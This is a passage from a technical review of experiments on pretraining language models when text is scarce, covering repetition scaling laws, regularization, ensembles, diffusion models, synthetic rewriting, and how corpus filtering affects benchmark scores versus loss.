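Xue and colleagues found that repetition harms larger models more, and Lovelace and colleagues included this effect in their formula. But Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that larger models do best with slightly more repeats than smaller ones. Chai and Xiong show that both findings can be right, because the experiments hold different variables fixed.

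In their runs, the extra loss compared with fresh text depends almost entirely on one quantity:

z = (R − 1) × N/U

This is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter, the same combination as in Lovelace's penalty. The extra loss is about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte. What happens to larger models therefore depends on whether they also get more text:

| What stays the same as models grow | Effect on z | Result in Chai and Xiong's experiments |
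|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Rises with model size | Best number of epochs falls from 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Nearly constant | Best number of epochs stays around 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), half of them from a sample seen 8 times | Falls slightly | Cost of repetition falls by a third from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters |

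The results in the table are for web text. Xue and colleagues gave every model the same text, as in the first row. Li and colleagues increased the amount of text with model size, as in the last row. Muennighoff and colleagues trained for four epochs at about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a z of about 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte. This is consistent with their finding that training for four epochs does little harm.

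The first row applies to a frozen corpus, where every increase in model size raises z. A developer with growing compute would therefore have to train for fewer epochs or accept more overfitting. In Chai and Xiong's fit for 500 million unique tokens, the lowest loss comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, using more compute for either size or epochs raises the loss. They note that much larger models trained for very few epochs might still do better, as Lovelace's formula predicts, but those models are outside the range they tested.

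### Repeating one scarce source

Developers usually repeat only the sources they value most, rather than a whole corpus, and fill the rest of the run with fresh web text. They can then repeat scarce sources many more times than they could repeat a whole corpus before the repetition hurts the model.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 experiments of this kind. The main experiments mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English and measured the loss on German. The best number of repeats rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Larger models began to overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss. Results for French, Swahili, mathematics and scientific papers were similar.

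These experiments compared repeating German text with adding more English, so they show only that another pass over the same German taught the model more German than extra English did. They don't show that the 15th pass adds much compared with fresh German text. The English text was never repeated, and Sedova and colleagues credit it with limiting overfitting. A shortage of text in one language is therefore fairly easy to manage while other text is plentiful, but that help would disappear if the supply of all text stopped growing.

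Chai and Xiong compared partial repetition with fresh text from the same source. Every combination they tried did worse than fresh text, but the gap was only about a quarter of what their formula for repeating whole corpora implies. For the same total number of repeats, repeating many documents once worked better than repeating a few documents several times.

Sedova and colleagues also tested whether it is better to repeat the best text or to accept somewhat worse text and repeat it less. The top 1% of a web corpus by quality score gave them 26 million tokens. By 30 billion training tokens, the best mixture using this text had a loss of 2.80 on high-quality documents, compared with 2.33 for text from the rest of the top 10%. A filter that kept only the top 5% did better than the looser one up to about 5 billion training tokens, and worse after that. Strict filtering therefore becomes less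 effective as training runs get longer, unless the supply of good text grows with them.

It is less clear which kinds of text tolerate the most repetition. Li and colleagues tested code, mathematics, medical text and Wikipedia in a mixture with fresh web pages. Mathematics did best with about five repeats and the others with fewer. Across all their settings, the best number of repeats was higher for sources with a lower loss, with a correlation of −0.94. But Chai and Xiong found that more predictable sources, such as code, suffer more from repetition. Li's correlation, though high, rests on only four kinds of text. The two groups also measured different things, since a source can lose value quickly when repeated and still be worth repeating in place of web pages.

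### From small models to frontier runs

Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 2 billion parameters, and conclusions can change even within that range. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on repeated passes over 100 million tokens from a scarce source, which made up 80% of each run. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes were better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. For a model with 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 by about 0.5 nats and used half the training tokens.

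Small models still helped narrow the choice. Wang and Kanamori used the shift in the whole loss curve between 35 and 80 million parameters to pick three candidate settings for larger models. On medical and legal text, these three included the best of the seven settings tested, both at 200 million parameters and at 520 million.

Short trial runs can point to the wrong data mixture even when the model size stays the same. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mixture of web pages and 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. When they used a trial with a sixteenth of the training tokens, their estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points. In such a short run, the model sees the Wikipedia text only a few times, so a large share of it looks harmless. When they also cut the Wikipedia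 text to a sixteenth, so that the number of repeats matched the full run, the error fell to 10 points. However, the same correction made the prediction worse for a model with 30 million parameters.

Formulas fitted to small models can also give very different predictions for large ones. Galactica, a scientific model with 120 billion parameters, made 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens. Lovelace's one-coefficient formula gives it an overfitting penalty of 0.08 nats, while the four-coefficient version, fitted to the same experiments, gives 0.7 nats. Either penalty is larger than the gain the formulas predict from the extra passes, so by these formulas the loss should have risen. But Muennighoff and colleagues report that Galactica's loss kept falling throughout training. Its corpus and training method were different, but the result is still a reason for caution in applying the penalty to a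 model more than a hundred times larger than those used to fit it.

The formulas agree more closely for overtrained models because these train on far more text per parameter. Huang and colleagues collected published figures for 257 models and found that the median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter. Even if those tokens came from four passes over the same data, the model would have seen 260 unique tokens per parameter, compared with about 5 in Muennighoff's largest four-epoch run.

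As an example, take a model the size of Llama 3 70B and replace its 15 trillion training tokens with four passes over 3.75 trillion. The table shows how much higher each formula predicts the loss would be than with 15 trillion fresh tokens:

| Formula | Extra loss, nats |
|---|---|
| Effective data, with the corrected Chinchilla constants | 0.001 |
| Lovelace, one coefficient | 0.001 |
| Chai and Xiong | 0.003 |
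| Lovelace, four coefficients | 0.014 |

The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that a single pass over the 3.75 trillion tokens would raise the loss by about 0.02 nats. Three of the four formulas therefore predict that repetition would remove most of that increase, while the last predicts it would remove only about a third. No published experiment has tested this at close to 70 billion parameters.

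## Experiments on getting more from a fixed body of text

Besides repeating the text it already has, a developer with no new text can change the training method so that the model memorizes less, give the model a different prediction task, or have another model rewrite the text. Researchers usually express the gain as a multiple of unique data. A method worth 2× does as well on a given corpus as the ordinary method would on twice as much distinct text. The multiples below range from 1.3× to 17.5×, but all come from corpora of 4 billion tokens or fewer, so applying them to trillions of tokens is a large extrapolation.

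### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Training on patterns that recur across many passages repeatedly reverses this shrinkage in the relevant parameters, while a parameter that only helps the model recite one passage tends to keep shrinking. Lovelace and colleagues had already found that stronger regularization removes most of the harm from repeating text.

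Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the lowest loss they could get from 200 million tokens of filtered web text, however much compute it took. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the best they could do was 3.75 nats. More epochs eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest models. With these settings the loss kept falling as models grew, following

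L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the ordinary method would with 2.09 times as much text. An infinitely large model would, by the formula, reach 3.43 nats, which is worth 2.29×.

### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions the developer averages. Kim and colleagues trained each member on the same 200 million tokens, but with a different random starting point and document order. The members learn somewhat different things, so their averaged predictions are better than those of any one member. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the formula predicts for a single model of any size.

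The study's best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the result expected from 3.75 times as much data. The headline figure of 5.17× is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. Members did best with more epochs and less weight decay than a model meant to work alone, so some overfitting by each member seems to help the ensemble. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain of 10×. Its ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens and matched what an ordinary model would need a billion tokens to reach.

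Running an ensemble takes as much compute as running all of its members. Distillation avoids this by training one small model on a mixture of the original text and text that the ensemble generates. The best ordinary 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight models of that size reached 3.32. A single distilled student of the same size reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The extra compute is therefore mainly in training, because the student takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model of its size.

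The largest gain in data efficiency, which Kim and colleagues put at 17.5×, comes from mathematics. They trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the 73-billion-token run used the original training settings, and better tuning would probably have raised its score, since smaller batches alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5% on the 4-billion-token sample.

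### Hiding part of the input

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a change that keeps the model and its task the same. At each step the model predicts the next tokens twice, once from the normal passage and once from a copy with some tokens hidden at random. Training minimizes

loss on the normal passage + λ × loss on the masked passage

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. With parts of the passage missing, the model can't rely as much on distinctive details that identify the passage and let it recite the rest.

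The method supplements strong weight decay. On 100 million tokens, it lowered the loss by 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 nats for one with 1.4 billion. Much of the improvement was in predictions that followed unusual contexts, such as rare names, mixed scripts and broken web text. The method also worked on program code, using settings tuned only on web pages.

Xu and colleagues estimate that masking is worth about 1.3× at 200 to 400 million tokens. This figure, like the 5.17× above, compares extrapolated limits for infinitely large models. On the same fitted curve, the 0.03-nat gain measured at 100 million tokens would be worth only about 1.1×. The benchmark evidence is also weak, since the largest gain, on yes-or-no reading questions, raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

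### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides, with the hidden share ranging from almost none of the passage to all of it. To generate text, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps. Training hides a different set of tokens each time a passage is repeated, so the model gets a new prediction problem, while an autoregressive model gets the same one every time.

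Diffusion models learn inefficiently from a single pass over the text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the same compute, a diffusion model needs 2 to 5 times as much text as an autoregressive one. Their advantage over autoregressive models appears only after many epochs.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on samples of 25 to 100 million tokens. On the largest sample, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They also fitted Muennighoff's effective-data formula to both. The constant R*, which sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, was about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. With those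 values, 100 epochs are worth about 31 epochs of fresh text to an autoregressive model and about 91 to a diffusion model.

In a second study, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated the advantage of diffusion models at more than 3×. A diffusion model with a billion parameters, trained on 500 million unique tokens, matched an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion unique tokens. With larger corpora, the autoregressive model was still ahead when training ended at 96 billion tokens. To test a more realistic case, they trained one model of each type, both with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive model early in training on two coding benchmarks and only near the end on two others.

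Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times the training compute of an autoregressive one to reach its full potential. Generating text with a diffusion model also takes between 16 and 4,700 times as many operations, depending on the text's length, although a chip can do many of them in parallel.

The compute diffusion needs to catch up also grows faster than the corpus. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that it rises as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. Their formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens and about 3 × 10³⁰ for 10 trillion, which is tens of thousands of times more than the preview of Llama 4 Behemoth used. The formula is not reliable that far beyond its data, but even if it overestimates by a factor of a thousand, diffusion would not be a practical replacement for missing web text. It makes more sense for a small, valuable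 corpus. However, Ni and colleagues' scaling-law study predicts that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rose. That run would take 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the prediction comes from a fitted curve.

### Better baselines for diffusion

The studies that favour diffusion compared it with autoregressive models that used the standard weight decay of 0.1. Those models overfit badly after many epochs, as Kim and colleagues had found.

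Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, separated the ingredients. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six benchmarks. One of the changes they tried was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step:

| Training method | Average score |
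|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive, with randomly masked input | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout | 51.3 |

Masking the input of an autoregressive model reproduced more than 90% of the gain from diffusion, and ordinary regularization did better than either masking or diffusion. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the loss from rising but barely improved the scores. Dropout in the layers between them gave the best results.

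Xu and colleagues then gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens:

| | Weight decay 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, diffusion leads by 0.28 nats, but with strong weight decay the lead disappears. Diffusion could still have a small advantage, because a diffusion model's measured loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues tuned the weight decay for the autoregressive model.

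Not every result fits this explanation. Ni and colleagues found that dropout and masking narrowed the gap between autoregressive and diffusion models without closing it. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from masking or attention dropout, but an autoregressive model trained on 16 different token orders nearly matched diffusion, so predicting text in many orders may itself help. Still, neither team tried strong weight decay, which gets an autoregressive model to about the same loss with far less compute. The 3× figure therefore probably reflects a poorly regularized baseline.

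Ni and colleagues also found that benchmark scores of their overfitted autoregressive models kept improving after the loss had started to rise. The models had become overconfident, which raises the loss whenever they are wrong, but the gap between the probabilities they assigned to right and wrong answers kept widening. Loss can therefore exaggerate the harm from too many epochs in any experiment on repetition.

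### Rewriting with a language model

Rewriting lets a model train on the same content in different words. Moonshot used it for *Kimi K2*, on text rich in factual knowledge and on mathematics. For the knowledge text, a language model rewrote each document in various styles and perspectives. It rewrote long documents in short pieces, using the earlier pieces as context, and Moonshot then compared the meaning of each rewrite with its source. For mathematics, Moonshot rewrote documents as study notes and translated good material from other languages into English.

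Before using the method widely, Moonshot tested it on an early snapshot of the model with a set of encyclopedia text. The scores are from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite of each document | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewrites of each document | 1 | 28.9% |

About 70% of the improvement came from the first rewrite. *Kimi K2* reports similar results on other large collections, which Moonshot rewrote at most twice each. The test shows that models learn facts better from rewritten text than from repeated text. It did not include training on ten times as much fresh text, so it can't show how much unique data the rewrites are worth.

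In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic rewrites in the same setting as before, with 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every document as an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times, and mixed the results with repeated original text. The loss on ordinary web pages fell from 3.55 to 3.41, a 1.48× gain in data efficiency, although the rewrites looked nothing like web pages. By 32 rewrites, the curve was nearly flat and most of the available gain had been reached.

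The rewrites averaged 708 tokens for each of 164,000 documents, so 32 sets total 3.7 billion tokens. They had about the same effect as 96 million tokens of new human text, so a rewritten token was worth, on average, about a fortieth of a new human-written token.

Kim and colleagues got more out of the same number of rewrites by joining them. Placing all the rewrites of a document one after another, followed by the original, raised the gain to 1.64×. In a second version, they split each document into pieces and had the larger model write a short explanation of how each piece leads to the next. This raised the gain to 1.80×. Both methods let them train for up to five times as many steps before overfitting. When they trained for only as long as with ordinary rewrites, the joined documents were still better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

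### Training the rewriter

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger multiples. They used reinforcement learning to train a small rewriter model, with about a billion parameters, rewarding it for text that was well written, faithful to its source, and most useful to the model being pretrained. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and produced a new set of documents.

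They gave models with 0.4 to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. Rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition, and 8.6 times in one setting with slightly more text. These figures rest on average scores across nine benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with the 1.48× to 1.80× that Kim and colleagues measured from loss. The individual scores for the 2-billion-parameter model show why this matters:

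| Benchmark | 4 billion tokens, repeated | 4 billion tokens, with rewrites | 70 billion fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 39.8% | 47.3% | 41.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 37.5% | 44.2% | 40.8% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 52.1% | 53.9% | 56.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.1% | 71.1% | 73.5% |
| Average of all nine | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

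Training on the rewrites gives a higher average benchmark score than training on 17 times as much fresh text, but not higher scores on HellaSwag or PIQA. Many of the rewrites turn a document into questions and answers, and the third reward measures how useful a text is with a collection of instruction-style tasks. A model trained on such text probably learns how to answer benchmark questions as well as what the documents contain. Yu and Xiong also report gains on held-out text, but the claim that 4 billion tokens can replace 70 billion holds only for certain skills.

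Training the small rewriter model raised the share of its question-and-answer rewrites that had a correct, supported answer from 35% to 96%. In the 400-million-parameter setting, the trained rewriter closed 79% of the gap between repeated and fresh text, compared with 39% for the untrained one.

All of these methods start from human text. A faithful rewrite adds no facts to the original, but the rewriter may stray from it and include facts from its own training data. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the 200 million in the corpus it rewrote, so some of the 1.48× may come from human text outside that corpus. If the supply of text had stopped growing, the rewriter would also have had less to learn from.

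Kim and colleagues argue that this borrowed knowledge isn't the main cause of the gains, because the gains were larger for a student model five times the size, which had less to learn from the rewriter. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites. Both points are reasonable, but no one in these studies trained the rewriter and the student from scratch on the same limited corpus.

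### Combining the methods at larger scale

Some of these gains add up when methods are combined, but others overlap. Masking lowered the loss on top of strong weight decay, and Kim and colleagues found that rewriting lowered the loss limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models by at least 0.12 nats, from 3.31. By their data-scaling law, that would raise the total gain from about 3.2× to about 4.7×. Diffusion and strong weight decay, however, both work by preventing overfitting, so their gains can't simply be multiplied together. An ensemble of models that had each learned from a copy of itself was also no better than an ordinary ensemble.

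Rewriting has the strongest evidence at scale, since *Kimi K2* used it in a training run of 15.5 trillion tokens and almost a third of the *Nemotron-CC* corpus is synthetic. But a developer's use of a method doesn't show how much unique text it replaced, which has only been measured on small corpora.

The large gains from weight decay and ensembles are the hardest to carry over to larger training runs. Kim and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that the multiples would stay about the same for larger corpora, but this assumes that models grow along with the text. Their largest model had seven parameters for every unique token, while Llama 3 405B had one for every 39 tokens. To match the experiment's ratio, a model trained on Llama 3's corpus would need about 100 trillion parameters. At the sizes developers use, there is much less overfitting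 for these methods to prevent.

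## Experiments that swap old and new training corpora

Researchers can also measure what text contributes by holding compute fixed and swapping the corpus. In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment by Patel and Han that did this. Replacing a 2019 corpus with one from 2025 helped as much as multiplying the training compute by 12, and replacing the 2019 training recipe with one from 2025 helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. But the runs were so short that even the 2019 corpus probably held more text than they needed, so most of the gain from newer corpora must have come from better-chosen text. More recent work on unfiltered web pages suggests that the volume of text matters more when a large model has much more compute than good text.

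### Crossing recipes with corpora

Patel and Han picked one public training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar choices. The first recipe is GPT-2's, and the last comes from OLMo-2, an open model. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, and its developers used a trained classifier to select pages likely to improve a model.

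They trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same corpus to find the best one. They then scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate the gain from a new corpus, they found the smallest budget at which it matched the old corpus's score at 10¹⁹ operations.

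| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Newer recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | about 15× |

The last total comes from compounding the yearly rate over six years.

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. A simple model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores, and they conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. However, the compute gains overlap. Fully independent gains would multiply to about 44×, but the measured gain from changing both is only a third of that. Scale may explain some of the overlap, because a model trained on the new corpus matches the old score with less than 10¹⁸ operations, and many newer training methods may have little effect in such a small run. Each combination was also trained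 only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 12% of variance is random variation and how much is real interaction between recipe and corpus.

Patel and Han's comparison probably undervalues recipes for a second reason. They point out that much research on models has gone into making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory. Those benefits don't show up at 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. They also gave every recipe the same tokenizer and tuned little besides the learning rate, so they expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars. At the largest budget, GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's, despite being newer.

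The researchers suspect that the gain from better data shrinks with scale, because a large model has the capacity to learn both poor and good text. They didn't test synthetic data, expert-written data or text from new sources. The combined gain of 1.57× a year is well below the roughly 3× a year that statistical studies of released models suggest.

### Token budgets

Patel and Han don't list how many tokens each run used, but the budgets allow an estimate. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal runs would have had these sizes:

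| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 29 million | 0.6 billion | 6% |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 million | 1.8 billion | 20% |
| 3.16 × 10¹⁸ | 162 million | 3.2 billion | 36% |
| 10¹⁹ | 289 million | 5.8 billion | 64% |

The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters could differ from 20. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found an optimum of 10 to 12 on filtered web text, which would lower the largest run to between 4.1 and 4.5 billion tokens. The optimum would have to be about 49 for a run of 10¹⁹ operations to use all 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText in one pass. Some of the smallest models in the sweep may have repeated part of the corpus, but a second pass helps nearly as much as fresh text.

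On these benchmarks, the newer corpus, UltraFineWeb, reached the same score as OpenWebText with a twelfth of the compute, or about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is enough to train a model with 83 million parameters on 1.7 billion tokens. The same score with OpenWebText took 5.8 billion tokens and a model more than three times as large.

Models trained on the Pile also scored much lower than those trained on OpenWebText, even though the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of 22 sources, has more than 20 times as much text. The Pile includes code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, and Patel and Han think this material does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in longer runs, which would need more text than OpenWebText contains.

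Volume does matter indirectly, because a strict filter needs a lot of text to choose from. If a filter keeps one token in a hundred, it needs a pool of 580 billion tokens to supply the 5.8 billion in the largest run. But most of the corpora in the experiment are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. Developers could still have gained much of the 12× by filtering that archive better, even if it had stopped growing. They would have lost nearly all of the 12× if they had only had OpenWebText. Patel and Han also note that the gains from re-filtering a fixed stock of text are limited.

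### Benchmarks and filters

The 12× gain depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models on different selections of web text. Their own method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), uses a small model to convert benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into vectors, so that similar texts are close together. BETR scores each document by its best rank among the closest matches to any one question. It then trains a fast classifier to predict these scores and uses it to rank the whole corpus.

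The table shows how much compute two selections saved compared with RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered web corpus. Both kept the top 10% of tokens. DCLM-Baseline's filter selects text that resembles instruction data and explanations on Reddit.

| Benchmark | DCLM-Baseline | BETR |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2× | 17.9× |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5.7× | 5.7× |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 1.7× | 1.9× |
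| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 1.2× | 3.1× |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1.0× | 9.7× |
| Average score on ten benchmarks | 2.6× | 4.7× |

DCLM-Baseline cut the compute needed for school science questions by a factor of ten but made no difference on PIQA. Targeting the benchmarks raised the gain on PIQA to nearly tenfold. After 1.4 trillion tokens, a model trained on the BETR selection averaged 66.5% on the ten targeted benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline, but it averaged 44.2% on 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. Developers of public corpora usually test their filters on benchmarks and keep the ones that score well, so some of the progress in corpora since 2019 probably comes from matching standard tests more closely.

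Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2026) found that filtering can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss. They trained classifiers to tell a small, trusted set of documents from ordinary web pages, then kept only the highest-scoring web pages. With most trusted sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But loss on the trusted documents fell at first and then rose, and with two of the sets the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering.

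They trace this to what the classifier measures. A page's score depends on

probability of the page in the trusted set / probability of the page on the web

A page can therefore score highly because it is unlike typical web pages, even if it is not very typical of the trusted set either. The filter works mainly by removing bad pages. In one test, the researchers trained a model directly on a large "trusted" corpus they had built and got 50.1% accuracy. When they instead used that corpus only to filter web pages for training, accuracy was 53.8%. Patel and Han would probably have found a smaller gain from newer corpora if they had measured loss on a fixed set of documents instead of benchmark scores.

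### Filtered and unfiltered web pages

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens when compute is plentiful and text isn't. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, the 240-trillion-token archive of raw Common Crawl text, and applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
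| No excessive repetition within a page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (also deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, tuning weight decay and using as many epochs as were useful. They then measured average loss on three collections of cleaner text: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus called Cosmopedia.

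At low compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst of the six. A 15-million-parameter model never did as well on it as on the four looser filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner for larger models. A one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text reached the lowest loss in the experiment, 3.37 nats. Benchmark results were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

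Because 14 million tokens may be too few for a fair test of DCLM-Baseline, Mohri and colleagues repeated that part of the experiment with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version used. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

Unfiltered text helped in Mohri's experiment because there was more of it. Every filter reduced the amount of distinct text, so models trained on filtered text had to repeat it more. Sedova and colleagues separated the effects of quality and repetition by dividing text into quality bands that didn't overlap. When they repeated all the bands equally, higher-quality text consistently gave a lower loss.

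### Junk text

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample to find out how much bad text a model can tolerate. One was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words, and the other was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt small models. At 330 million parameters, however, nearly every mixture with shuffled pages beat the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, and the model trained on it still had a falling loss at 100 billion tokens. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, so a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Random strings contain no such information, but the harm they did also shrank as models grew.

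The shuffled text did damage one skill, predicting the first few tokens of a document, because a model can't yet tell at that point whether the text will be normal or scrambled. After that, it can recognize which kind it is reading and apply what it has learned about that kind. Small models don't have enough capacity to learn both kinds well.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) used controlled amounts of noise and also found that models tolerate moderate corruption. The effective amount of data fell proportionally less than its quality did.

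False statements are a different problem, because a model can't set them aside so easily. Mohri and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which the probability of an answer is the share of relevant training passages that support it. If a share p supports the right answer, filtering improves the loss on that question by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

where w is the share of wrong passages that the filter keeps and r is the share of right ones. Filtering helps only if it removes wrong passages at a higher rate than right ones. In a small check of web pages matched to exam questions on four subjects, a language model judged far more pages to support the correct answer than to contradict it. The counts put p between about 0.92 and 1. Even a perfect filter could then improve the loss by at most 0.08 nats. A strict filter that happened to keep 2% of the wrong passages and 1% of the right ones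 would make it worse.

The check covers only a few topics with distinctive keywords, so it is weak evidence about subjects where false claims are common. The model also leaves out the training compute wasted on irrelevant pages, and saving that compute is the main reason to filter in practice.

### Extrapolating to the whole crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the web, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb with larger samples. For a model with a billion parameters, they measured how long it had to train on unfiltered text to beat the best result from RefinedWeb:

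| Unfiltered sample | Epochs needed | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | about 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models needed fewer epochs, while a model with 80 million parameters never caught up on the largest sample.

They then estimated the compute at which the full 240 trillion tokens would beat their RefinedWeb subset. Two estimates, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs, both came out near 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

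The two estimates match on compute but imply very different training runs, neither of which resembles anything developers train today. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with 17 trillion parameters on 10,000 trillion tokens, or about 42 passes over the archive. With only four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

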